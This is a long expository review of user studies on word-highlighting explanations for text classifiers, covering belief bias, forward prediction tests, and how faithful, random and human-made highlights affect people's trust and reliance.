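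Two arguments illustrate the bias. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. Both arguments are logically valid, but people are more likely to reject the one about birds. Time pressure makes the bias stronger, which is a concern for studies with crowdworkers, who earn more per hour if they work fast.

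González and colleagues gave 123 crowdworkers questions with Wikipedia passages and asked them to mark the words a model would give as its answer. Some saw no highlights, while others saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores, computed with either integrated gradients or plain gradients. Everyone saw the model's actual answer after each guess, so they could learn how it behaved.

González and colleagues used two versions of BERT. One was trained to answer questions and was right about 75 per cent of the time. The other was trained to find the last word of the question and return the first place where it occurs in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". The researchers also tested both models on passages with an added distractor sentence of a kind that misleads models but not people.

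The table shows the share of guesses that matched the model's answer. Each person made 35 guesses, and the main analysis excludes the first 15 as practice.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients, with practice | Plain gradients, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Accurate model, distractors | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
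| Strange rule | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Strange rule, distractors | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Without highlights, people rarely guessed what the strange model would answer, and feedback after every question didn't help. They gave the correct answer to the question 48 per cent of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Belief bias explains this well, since many of them were evidently still answering the question themselves. With highlights, they gave the correct answer much less often (22 per cent with integrated gradients and 6 per cent with plain gradients) and the model's answer much more often. Highlights can therefore overcome people's expectations, at least when the rule is simple and feedback is immediate.

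The ranking of the two methods also changed, with integrated gradients slightly ahead for the accurate model and plain gradients clearly ahead for the strange one. A researcher who had tested only the accurate model would have recommended integrated gradients, which worked less well when people couldn't rely on their own beliefs.

This reversal depends on leaving out the practice trials. When they are included, plain gradients do better for both models. González and colleagues note that people needed longer to learn from integrated gradients. The two sets of figures imply that people using that method almost never guessed the strange model's answer during practice. Belief bias explains why the choice of model matters, but not why one method was easier to learn from. González and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may have highlighted words that seemed irrelevant to laypeople.

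The task was question answering, and the answer was a string of words from the passage, so a highlight could contain it. For the accurate model, integrated gradients raised the rate at which people found the correct answer from 46 to 88 per cent. Much of the improvement in predicting that model could therefore have come from help with reading the passage, not from understanding the model better. The size of the gains is weak evidence about highlighted reviews, because a sentiment label isn't a word in the review and a highlight can only suggest it indirectly.

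### Choosing the better of two models

In a second experiment, 48 crowdworkers saw the highlights of two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. When choosing between the accurate model and the strange one, they were right 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with plain gradients, but the difference wasn't significant.

González and colleagues then replaced the strange model with a smaller version of BERT that behaved sensibly but had an F1 score about 20 points lower than the accurate model's. People were still right 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients, but only 52 per cent of the time with integrated gradients, which is about chance.

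In the first comparison, people only had to reject the model whose highlights made no sense. In the second, both models roughly matched their expectations, so they had to examine the highlights more closely to identify the worse one. This failed with integrated gradients, perhaps because the method highlighted words that seemed irrelevant. In their comments, about half of the participants complained of such words, compared with about 15 per cent for plain gradients.

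Belief bias can't be the whole explanation, since the same change of model hardly affected people who saw plain gradients. González and colleagues didn't measure which method was more faithful, and they point out that it might be integrated gradients. An engineer might be able to use highlights that crowdworkers found irrelevant.

This kind of test favours models with plausible highlights. If two equally accurate sentiment classifiers both depended on directors' names, people would probably choose the one that highlighted "superb" over the one that highlighted "Larkin", even though only the "Larkin" highlight would be faithful.

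### Why accurate models make poor tests

González and colleagues criticise a 2018 forward prediction study by Nguyen because its sentiment model largely agreed with people and its participants had no training phase in which to learn how the explanations related to the outputs. The participants could probably do the task by reading the reviews and ignoring the explanations.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a classifier with two labels. Let *m* be the model's accuracy and *h* the reader's, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. A reader who ignores the highlights and always guesses the correct label will match the model with probability

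*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*).

If a reader labels 92 per cent of reviews correctly, the model labels 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent, the reader can predict the model's labels with an accuracy of about 0.84 just by giving their own. The reader will seem to understand the model well despite having learned nothing about it. If researchers instead choose reviews so that the model is right on exactly half, the same reader will score 0.50.

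Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this second design. They balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so guessing the true label didn't help. They also tested people before and after showing them explanations. The forward prediction test used new examples without explanations, because an explanation could have given away the output. LIME's explanations, for example, listed the predicted probability.

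Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses about film-review sentences and a table of personal data used to predict income. In a second type of test, they saw a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the text.

None of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy on text across the two types of test. From a baseline of about 63 per cent, accuracy rose by 0.99 percentage points with LIME (*p* = 0.83) and by 3.8 points with the best method. The confidence intervals for text extended roughly 10 points either side, so a moderate benefit remains possible. On the income data, LIME gave a significant gain of 11.25 points.

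Two of their examples show when highlighted words help readers predict how a model will label an edited sentence. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and LIME gave high weights to "funny" and "moment". An edited version kept both words, so readers could infer that the label would stay the same. For a sentence about a "bittersweet film", LIME gave only small weights to a few words. The edited version changed three of these words and the label flipped, but nothing in the weights suggested that it would.

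González and colleagues object to hiding the explanations during the test. They argue that a person can't learn a model's behaviour from so few examples and will fall back on belief bias, and some of Hase and Bansal's students did say the lessons were hard to remember. But hiding the highlights tests whether people have learned anything that carries over to other texts, whereas showing them tests whether people can infer the output for the text in front of them. Hiding them would also expose Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights random punctuation when the model is wrong, since people can't use a highlighted comma in one review to predict the output for the next.

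Later studies that hid the highlights had similar results. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), each crowdworker saw 60 film reviews, 40 with explanations, and guessed the model's output for the 20 without. The explanations did not clearly improve their guesses. Some researchers now use language models in place of human guessers because they are cheaper. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), these simulators can bypass the explanations. People can do much the same by relying on their own beliefs.

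### When readers have no beliefs to fall back on

Another way to control for belief bias is to choose a task people know very little about. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used classifiers that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with almost 90 per cent accuracy, while people manage only about 60 per cent. The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's output, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence. During training they saw highlights and could watch them and the output change as they typed.

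Even with this much practice, highlights didn't help people predict the output. They predicted a BERT classifier's output correctly 57.1 per cent of the time without highlights, 56.4 per cent with LIME and 56.6 per cent with integrated gradients. People did pay attention to the highlights, making around 40 per cent of all their edits to the top fifth of highlighted words.

Participants benefited from a list of words that the BERT classifier generally associated with genuine or fake reviews, together with highlights from a simple model trained to imitate it. Those who trained with these lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on new reviews, compared with 9.2 points for those who trained without explanations. However, they were no better at predicting its output. They had learned some of the words that influenced the classifier but not how it combined them.

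These experiments used real attribution methods of uncertain faithfulness, so a failure could come from the method or the reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two by inventing both the data and the classifier. Their 200 participants saw wavy line graphs, each with a peak or dip that determined its class, among random bumps of similar size. A highlight marked where to look. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only part of it covered the peak or dip.

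| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness clearly mattered here. When 70 per cent of the highlight was in the right place, people did little better than chance, and lowering that share further had no detectable effect. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. The test used line graphs rather than text, and people have no opinions about which bump in a graph should matter. With a film review and an accurate classifier, people's own reading of the review could make up for a bad highlight, so a similar test might find no effect of faithfulness.

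Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights, only 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the outputs, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. A highlight marks the evidence without explaining how the model uses it. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, most participants judged word highlighting negatively, and one asked for a short note on why the highlighted words were relevant.

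People are also poor judges of whether highlights have helped them. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59 per cent of people shown fully correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of the worst group, who were close to guessing. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better on texts whose explanations they rated more highly. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), people became 13 per cent worse at predicting a detector's output after seeing LIME explanations, yet rated LIME the most useful of three methods.

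Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's explanations of its answers. Participants' confidence in predicting GPT-4's answers to related questions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

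## Experiments on trust in faithful, random and human-like highlights

Highlights that teach people little about a model can still change how much they trust it. To test this, researchers can keep a classifier's labels the same and vary only the highlighted words, so that any difference in trust comes from the highlights. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared highlights of words that a classifier relied on, highlights of random words, and no highlights.

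### Real and random highlights on tweets

Participants imagined that they managed social media for a company aimed at 15- to 20-year-olds and had to identify offensive tweets. They first labelled 15 tweets on their own. Then they labelled 15 tweets that were described as "very similar", this time while seeing a classifier's labels. These were the same tweets, so Papenmeier and colleagues could count how often participants changed their labels. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about trust.

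The study used three classifiers. The best was a neural network with an accuracy of 0.97. The second added up a weight for each word, and the researchers deliberately lowered its accuracy to 0.76 by setting every weight to 1 or −1. The third was the same kind of network as the first but trained on reversed labels, which gave it an accuracy of only 0.03. Each participant was in one of nine groups, one for each combination of the three classifiers and three displays. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid answers, or about 32 per group.

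The tweets averaged 14 to 15 words, and the highlights covered four. The researchers checked the faithful highlights with a form of the sufficiency test, giving each classifier only the four highlighted words and counting how often it produced the same label as for the whole tweet. The accurate classifier produced the same label 98 per cent of the time with the faithful words and 74 per cent with the random words. The other two classifiers had similar results.

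The random highlights were therefore less faithful, but they still carried some information about the labels. Half of the tweets were offensive, so words with no information would have reproduced about half of the labels. When four words are picked at random from a 15-word tweet, any given word has a 27 per cent chance of being included, so some random highlights will have included the offensive word. In one of the ten sets of tweets, the random words reproduced the accurate classifier's label 93 per cent of the time.

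The table shows average self-reported trust. A higher score means more trust, and the standard deviations were 0.4 or 0.5.

| Classifier accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.76 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.03 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust most. Even the least trusted version of the accurate classifier scored higher than every version of the other two. Neither faithful nor random highlights raised trust at any level of accuracy. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the medium-accuracy classifier, while faithful ones made no difference. Both kinds lowered trust in the accurate classifier.

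Papenmeier and colleagues think highlights can disappoint people who expect a classifier to reason as they do. Without highlights, a classifier can disappoint them only by getting a label wrong, which the accurate one rarely did. This would explain why even faithful highlights lowered trust in it. They suggest that faithful highlights also gave people some idea of why the middling classifier made mistakes, which could have offset the disappointment. The study didn't ask people how sensible they found the highlights, so both explanations are guesses.

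The questionnaire may also have hidden small effects. The trust score averaged all 19 items, which covered the system's reliability and predictability, but also people's general tendency to trust and their familiarity with automated systems. Highlighting four words is unlikely to change people's answers on the last two topics.

Asking people how predictable a classifier is may not measure its predictability. The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so the two were equally predictable. Yet people rated the best classifier about 3 for predictability and the worst about 2. They seem to have rated how often the classifier agreed with them.

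### Changing one's answer to match the classifier

Reliance followed a different pattern from stated trust. The next table shows how often people switched from their first answer to the classifier's, as a share of their chances to switch.

| Classifier accuracy | To a wrong answer: faithful | To a wrong answer: random | To a wrong answer: none | To a right answer: faithful | To a right answer: random | To a right answer: none |
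|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

People who saw the accurate classifier without highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to switch to its wrong answers. People shown faithful highlights did so six times as often (0.36 against 0.06), a statistically significant difference. They switched to its right answers at about the same rate (0.32), whereas people without highlights switched to right answers much more often than to wrong ones (0.26). If this result holds up, faithful highlights made people's reliance on the classifier less appropriate.

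One possible reason is that something in the text usually makes a classifier's mistake look reasonable. If it labels a friendly tweet offensive because of a swear word, highlighting that word is faithful, but it also gives the reader a reason to accept the wrong label.

However, these rates come from very few decisions. The accurate classifier made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had about one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With 32 people in each group, rates of 0.36, 0.17 and 0.06 correspond to roughly twelve, five and two people. The gap between faithful and random highlights is too small to show that people respond to faithfulness itself. With the two weaker classifiers, which made many more mistakes, the highlights hardly affected how often people switched to a wrong answer.

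Random highlights had a different effect on people using the middling classifier, who accepted fewer of its correct answers (0.19, compared with 0.33 without highlights). But when they had made the same mistake as the classifier in the first round, they were more likely to correct it in the second (0.19, compared with 0.05). The odd highlights seem to have made them suspicious of the classifier in general, whether it was right or wrong.

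*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust, argues that designers should encourage distrust of wrong predictions and of explanations that reveal them. People had reason to distrust the random highlights, but the highlights did not show which labels were wrong. The classifier was equally accurate with or without them, so people who trusted it less because of them misjudged it.

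Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues to explain why stated trust and behaviour differed. People in that experiment complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one unless complying had serious consequences. Perhaps people follow highlighted labels similarly inattentively, and think about the highlights only when answering a questionnaire about them. However, Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and want further studies to validate the measure.

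### The missing comparison

Random words are usually both unfaithful and implausible. Four random words from an insulting tweet will often miss the insult and include words like "the" and "my". When such highlights lower trust, people are probably reacting to how strange they look, since they can't see whether the classifier used those words. In terms of the Larkin review, the study compared a highlight like "superb", from a classifier that depends on "superb", with one like "The". It didn't test highlights that are plausible but unfaithful, such as "superb" from a classifier that depends on "Larkin".

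The study therefore can't show whether plausible but unfaithful highlights inflate trust. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and leave future research to test whether people also accept highlights that look meaningful but don't reflect the classifier.

Such a test needs a classifier whose reasons differ from the ones people would give. One group would see the name the classifier relies on, "Larkin", highlighted. Another would see "superb" highlighted, and a third would see no highlights. If people trusted the classifier most when "superb" was highlighted, comparing both groups with the third would show whether "superb" had raised trust or "Larkin" had lowered it. The test would also need reviews that the classifier gets wrong because it relies on the name, since only those would show whether the extra trust does harm.

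Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *It's Complicated*, re-examined how trust, accuracy and explanations are related. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that what people say about their trust may not predict what they do, as in the first study. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) also cites it for the point that people may see a system as trustworthy when it isn't. The 2019 study had concluded that no highlight could make people trust a bad classifier, but its bad classifier was wrong on 97 tweets in 100, so its errors were easy to notice. People would find it much harder to notice that a classifier is flawed if it has only one hidden weakness, like the Larkin one.

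In Lakkaraju and Bastani's fairwashing experiment and a study of only three people by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), participants believed explanations built to hide a model's use of gender or race. These results are direct evidence that explanations can deceive people.

### Random heat-maps on hotel reviews

In another experiment, random highlights made people follow a classifier more. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without the classifier's help, participants were right 51.1 per cent of the time, close to chance, while the classifier was right 87 per cent of the time. Each version of the display had 80 participants, who labelled 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

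The classifier added up a weight for each word. The real heat-map coloured the ten words with the largest weights, so it showed fairly directly what the classifier used, although not which label each word supported. The random heat-map coloured ten words chosen at random. Lai and Tan define trust as the share of reviews on which people gave the same label as the classifier, so it measures agreement rather than an attitude.

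People agreed with the classifier on 78.7 per cent of reviews when they saw its label with the real heat-map, and on 73.4 per cent with the random one. Both figures were significantly higher than for the label alone. The size of the increase follows from some of Lai and Tan's other results. Let *a* be the share of the classifier's correct labels that people followed and *b* the share of its wrong labels that they followed. Then

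agreement = 0.87*a* + 0.13*b*

correct decisions = 0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *b*)

When people saw only the label, 61.9 per cent of their decisions were correct. In every version with a label, people followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, so those who saw only the label can't have agreed with it more than about 66 per cent of the time. Random highlighting therefore raised agreement by at least 7 percentage points, more than half of the increase from the real heat-map.

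The same equations show how well people told right labels from wrong ones. With the real heat-map, 72.5 per cent of decisions were correct, which means people followed about 79 per cent of the correct labels and 74 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The difference was significant with the random heat-map (*p* = 0.015), so there is no sign that real highlights were better than random ones at helping people spot the classifier's mistakes.

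People still made better decisions with the real heat-map than with the label alone, because they deferred more to a classifier that was 87 per cent accurate. Telling them that accuracy figure raised correct decisions to 74.6 per cent, slightly more than the heat-map did.

Lai and Tan also told some people, falsely, that the classifier was only 50 per cent accurate. These people still made significantly more correct decisions than those who got no accuracy figure, even though advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing when there are two labels. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" cut agreement with it by about 10 points. People seemed to trust the classifier more when it came with any technical-looking detail, until they were told what the detail meant. Random highlights may work in the same way, like the empty reasons in Langer's experiment.

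### Why random highlights had opposite effects

The difference between the two tasks probably explains part of the conflict. Most people know which word makes a tweet offensive, so they can see that a random highlight is wrong, but few know which words indicate that a hotel review is fake. One of Lai and Tan's participants learned from the training examples that fake reviews use "my" and "I" a lot, which most readers wouldn't expect. If the real clues look arbitrary, random highlights can seem just as plausible. This is an interpretation, since neither study measured plausibility, but it suggests that random highlights lower trust when people can recognise them as nonsense and raise it when they can't.

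The studies also measured different things. Random highlights lowered stated trust in the accurate tweet classifier but appeared to make people more likely to adopt its wrong answers (0.17, compared with 0.06 without highlights). This is consistent with Lai and Tan's results, though the difference amounts to only three or four people.

The people judging tweets had also already given their own answers, while those judging hotel reviews saw the classifier's label from the start. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to decide, from a table of grades and personal data, whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Some decided before they saw an AI system's prediction, and others saw it immediately. Within each group, some also saw the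 three most relevant facts about the student highlighted in green or red.

The highlights increased stated trust only among people who had decided first, so an effect found with one procedure may not appear with the other. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because the people who judged tweets had also decided first, and highlights didn't raise their stated trust. Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between stated trust and how often people agreed with the system.

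The study's highlights come closer than random words to the missing comparison. No AI model made the predictions. The researchers picked four of the 15 cases at random for the "AI" to get wrong, and a simple rule then highlighted the facts that best fitted each prediction. The highlights probably looked sensible, but they couldn't reflect a model's computation. Highlights like these can therefore raise stated trust, at least under one procedure and with tables instead of text. No participant saw faithful highlights, so the study can't show whether they would have raised trust less.

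### Highlights made by people

Plausible highlights can also come from people. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 40 people to answer questions about short Wikipedia passages and explain their answers, either by highlighting words or in writing. Those who highlighted marked about 15 words on average. The researchers also had a BERT model answer questions from the same collection and explained its answers with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and a propagation method.

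On the words that people marked, the machine highlights overlapped with the human ones by only 16 to 24 per cent, depending on the method and on whether the person and the model had both answered correctly. The machine highlights were also scattered across the whole passage. To make them look more human, Pafla and colleagues showed only the 15 highest-scoring words.

Another 136 people then judged whether answers were correct. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one type of explanation or none. All believed that an AI system had produced both the answers and the explanations. In one example, the question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The model's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlighted words included "posthumously declared". The correct title, Khagan, appears earlier in the same sentence, but the highlighted phrase echoes the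 question and seems to support the wrong answer.

People rated human highlights as more helpful than machine highlights, but they rated a display that only marked the answer in the passage about as helpful as the human highlights. The human highlights may have seemed helpful mainly because they showed people where to look. Highlights may have done the same in González and colleagues' question-answering experiment.

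Trust in the AI system didn't differ significantly among people who saw human highlights, either kind of machine highlight, or highlights of the answer alone. This is weak evidence that plausibility has no effect on trust, since groups could be as small as 15 people and the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People's accuracy in judging the answers didn't differ significantly either. Highlights from integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw them judged the most answers correctly. People who saw no highlights also did better than those who saw human ones.

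Participants who trusted the system more did worse. Pafla and colleagues call this a dilemma, because an explanation that people find helpful is harmful when it supports a wrong answer. They also warn of "explanation confirmation bias", in which people check whether the highlighted words match what they consider relevant and take a match as a sign that the answer is right.

The researchers point out that the experiment's design explains part of this result. Half of the answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to distrust the system had an advantage.

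The human highlights also came with people's answers, while the machine highlights came with the model's, so participants were comparing explanations of different decisions. The human highlights weren't unfaithful to a model in the usual sense either, because they explained a person's answer that participants thought was a model's. A cleaner test would have attached the human highlights to the model's answers.

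Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also compared expert explanations with model-generated ones. They used heat-maps over words for a classification task and expert explanations for a multiple-choice task. According to Pafla and colleagues' summary, explanations could make people more likely to accept the AI system's answers whether or not those answers were correct. In Lai and Tan's experiment, too, the real heat-map increased agreement without clearly helping people tell good labels from bad ones.

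The effect of a human-like explanation may also depend on how accurate the model is. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had people estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI system. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they increased trust in the more accurate of two models. In the tweet study, by contrast, even faithful highlights lowered stated trust in the accurate classifier. The explanations and tasks were very different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they show that a sensible-looking explanation doesn't always increase trust.

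### Rating explanations of hate speech labels

In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) asked eight participants to rate explanations for 100 classifications of possible hate speech. Participants saw each classification in four versions: a BERT classifier's label with no explanation, an explanation written by a GPT model on its own, one GPT wrote after receiving BERT's label, and one it wrote with both the label and SHAP attribution scores. They scored every version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, which produced 9,600 ratings.

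Average trust in wrong classifications was 96 to 98 per cent of trust in correct ones. Aziz concludes that people didn't lower their trust when the system was wrong.

The percentages slightly understate the drop in trust, because the scale starts at 1 and not at 0. If trust averaged 4 for correct classifications, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.16 points on a scale with a four-point range, which is still small. But people may not have known that a classification was wrong, or may have disagreed that it was. Annotators often disagreed about the labels in HateXplain, one of the thesis's three sources of posts, so some participants may have trusted a "wrong" classification because they would have chosen it themselves.

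Every version with a written explanation scored higher than the bare label on all three scales. This is hard to interpret as over-trust in explanations, because the bare label gave people no explanation to find plausible or faithful. A poor explanation, such as one written for a different post, would have been a better baseline.

The thesis also reports that people couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The correlation between their faithfulness ratings and a reference measure of faithfulness was below 0.03. However, Aziz based the reference measure on the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked, so it measured agreement with the annotators rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

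The near-zero correlation shows that participants' ratings didn't follow the annotators' choice of words, which is surprising if people judge faithfulness by plausibility. Participants may have cared more about fluent writing than about which words an explanation cited, as Aziz suggests. The result could also reflect the annotators' disagreement about which words to mark. Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points but didn't help participants recognise explanations that matched the annotators' words.

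Eight people are also too few to show how readers in general respond, however many ratings each gives. If two of the eight gave everything high scores, they would raise the averages for both right and wrong classifications, and another thousand ratings from the same people wouldn't correct this.

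## How users respond to highlights that contradict their intuitions

Random highlights can lower trust, but a faithful highlight can look just as odd. Suppose a classifier labels a product review positive and highlights "problems". It may have picked up a false association from a few unusual reviews, or it may have learned that satisfied customers often write "no problems". Users have good reason to lose trust in the classifier only in the first case, but the highlighted word alone doesn't show them which case it is.

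### Odd words that are good evidence

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, distinguish two reasons a highlighted word can look odd. The classifier may have overfitted, meaning it learned a coincidence in its training data that doesn't hold for new texts, or the word may reflect a real pattern that isn't obvious from the word alone. In reviews of car products, for example, "fit" predicts a negative review because customers mention fit mainly when a product doesn't fit. They rarely praise a product for fitting, since they expect it to.

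Testing the classifier on new texts can expose overfitting, but an odd word that passes the test may still be a weakness. "Larkin" would pass if the new reviews were also of his good films. Similarly, the word "Chicago" predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, explain that people who invent a review tend to write out the hotel's full name, including the city. In reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, the names of those cities are among the strongest signs of a fake. "Chicago" is therefore a valid signal for Chicago hotels, but a classifier that has learned only that word will miss the same habit in a fake review of a Houston hotel. Whether people should distrust the classifier depends partly on where they plan to use it.

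A word that is good evidence overall can point to the wrong label in a particular review. The product-review classifiers gave each word a fixed weight, so "problems" counted towards a positive label in "problems since" as well as in "no more problems". A user who sees the word highlighted in an obvious complaint should doubt the label for that review without concluding that the whole classifier is broken.

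### Explaining why "problems" predicts a positive review

In the 2024 study, Qu and colleagues tested what helps people make sense of such words. They trained one classifier for each of five kinds of Amazon product, each on 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews. All five classifiers had an F1 score of at least 0.90 on new reviews. The researchers then took from each classifier the 200 words with the strongest positive weights and the 200 with the strongest negative ones.

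To find the unintuitive words, the researchers used the language model BART to estimate the probability that a word is positive in reviews of that kind of product. They selected positive words with a probability below 0.2 and negative words with a probability above 0.8. They also selected words with probabilities in between, which BART did not clearly rate as positive or negative. Finally, they kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse.

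The 300 crowdworkers took part in two phases. The first tested whether BART's estimates matched human intuition. Each person sorted ten words into "positive", "negative" and "not sure", and five people judged each word. Across 600 words, their judgments correlated with BART's estimates at 0.91.

In the second phase, each person saw four unintuitive words. For each one, they judged whether it was positive or negative, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The participants were in six groups of 50, and one group had no help. The other five saw one of these:

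- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases containing the word, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes"
- a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative
- the reviews and the chart
- the phrases and the chart

People without help judged the sentiment correctly half the time, no better than guessing. In only a quarter of their answers, they both judged the sentiment correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence. The table shows where each kind of help made a statistically significant difference.

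| Help | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.056) | Better |
| Chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Reviews and chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Phrases and chart | Better | Better | Better |

People who saw the chart did better, which isn't surprising because it nearly reveals the sentiment. But they were no better at explaining the association, and they didn't find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without help did. Ratings on all three rose when people saw the chart together with reviews or phrases. People apparently needed a reason they could recognise, and learning that the classifier was right wasn't enough. This conclusion is tentative because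 Qu and colleagues compared each group only with the group that had no help.

Some participants found subtle reasons for the unexpected highlights. One pointed out that people "don't tend to be happy if something just works", and another that "star" in the singular is a worse sign than "five stars". Others wrote only that a word such as "zipper" appeared more often in negative reviews.

The main limitation is that every word in the second phase was good evidence, so accepting it was always correct, and someone who had merely become more willing to accept odd words would have scored higher. A pie chart for "Larkin" would also show mostly positive reviews and could persuade people to accept a word they should be wary of. Example reviews might help a careful reader notice that the praise comes from other words, but the study didn't test this. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead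 people to accept a model's reasoning without understanding it. Their results suggest that a good explanation can reduce unwarranted distrust, but they don't show whether it would also reduce distrust that is warranted.

### What people do with unexplained words

The 2025 study of hotel reviews shows in more detail how people react to odd words that nobody explains. Qu and colleagues started with a simple classifier that detected fake reviews with an F1 score of 0.88. They then asked four language models what writing habits might explain its 30 most consistent cue words. The suggested explanation for "Chicago" was that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. For words such as "small", "quiet" and "bathroom", it was that genuine reviews describe specific features of the room.

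A language model can easily make up a convincing reason, so the researchers checked whether the suggested habits helped the same models detect fakes. All four models improved, with the F1 score of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rising from 0.59 to 0.66. This suggests that the habits are real as a group, but doesn't show that each one is. The researchers treat them as hypotheses about why the words are predictive, not as faithful accounts of the classifier.

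Eight people judged hotel reviews in a lab study. They saw the classifier's label and highlighted words in both phases, but only in one phase was each word explained by a suggested habit. The researchers told them the classifier could be wrong.

All eight people were confused by the highlighted words alone. They tried to work out why the classifier had highlighted them, and if they couldn't, they either ignored the highlights or invented a reason, which varied from person to person. Qu and colleagues (2024) report a similar outcome in an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, where participants made up explanations for words that the researchers had coloured at random.

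Users who invent a reason for a highlight can be misled about how the classifier treats other texts, while those who ignore the highlight just learn nothing about the classifier. A reader might decide that "Chicago" is suspicious because tourists write fake reviews, and then expect the classifier to flag every review that mentions sightseeing.

When the highlights came with suggested habits, seven of the eight participants accepted the suggestions that matched their own rules of thumb and rejected the rest. One agreed that extreme superlatives are suspicious but disagreed with other suggestions. Another said explanations increased their confidence only when the reasoning made sense. Qu and colleagues describe this as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is.

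The interviews show that people were selective, but not that they accepted correct labels more often than wrong ones. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people without help could hardly tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so their rules of thumb are a poor filter. This kind of selection looks much like belief bias, and it would tend to remove true but surprising reasons, which people could learn the most from.

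An earlier experiment with 220 crowdworkers, which Qu and colleagues summarise in the same paper, provides better evidence of learning. Participants who received the suggested habits were significantly better at detecting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who saw only the predictive words. They had learned something about these reviews, but the result doesn't show how well they understood the classifier.

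### Gendered words in biographies

Some highlights contradict people's sense of what is fair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI system gave everyone the same recommendations, but the highlights differed between three groups.

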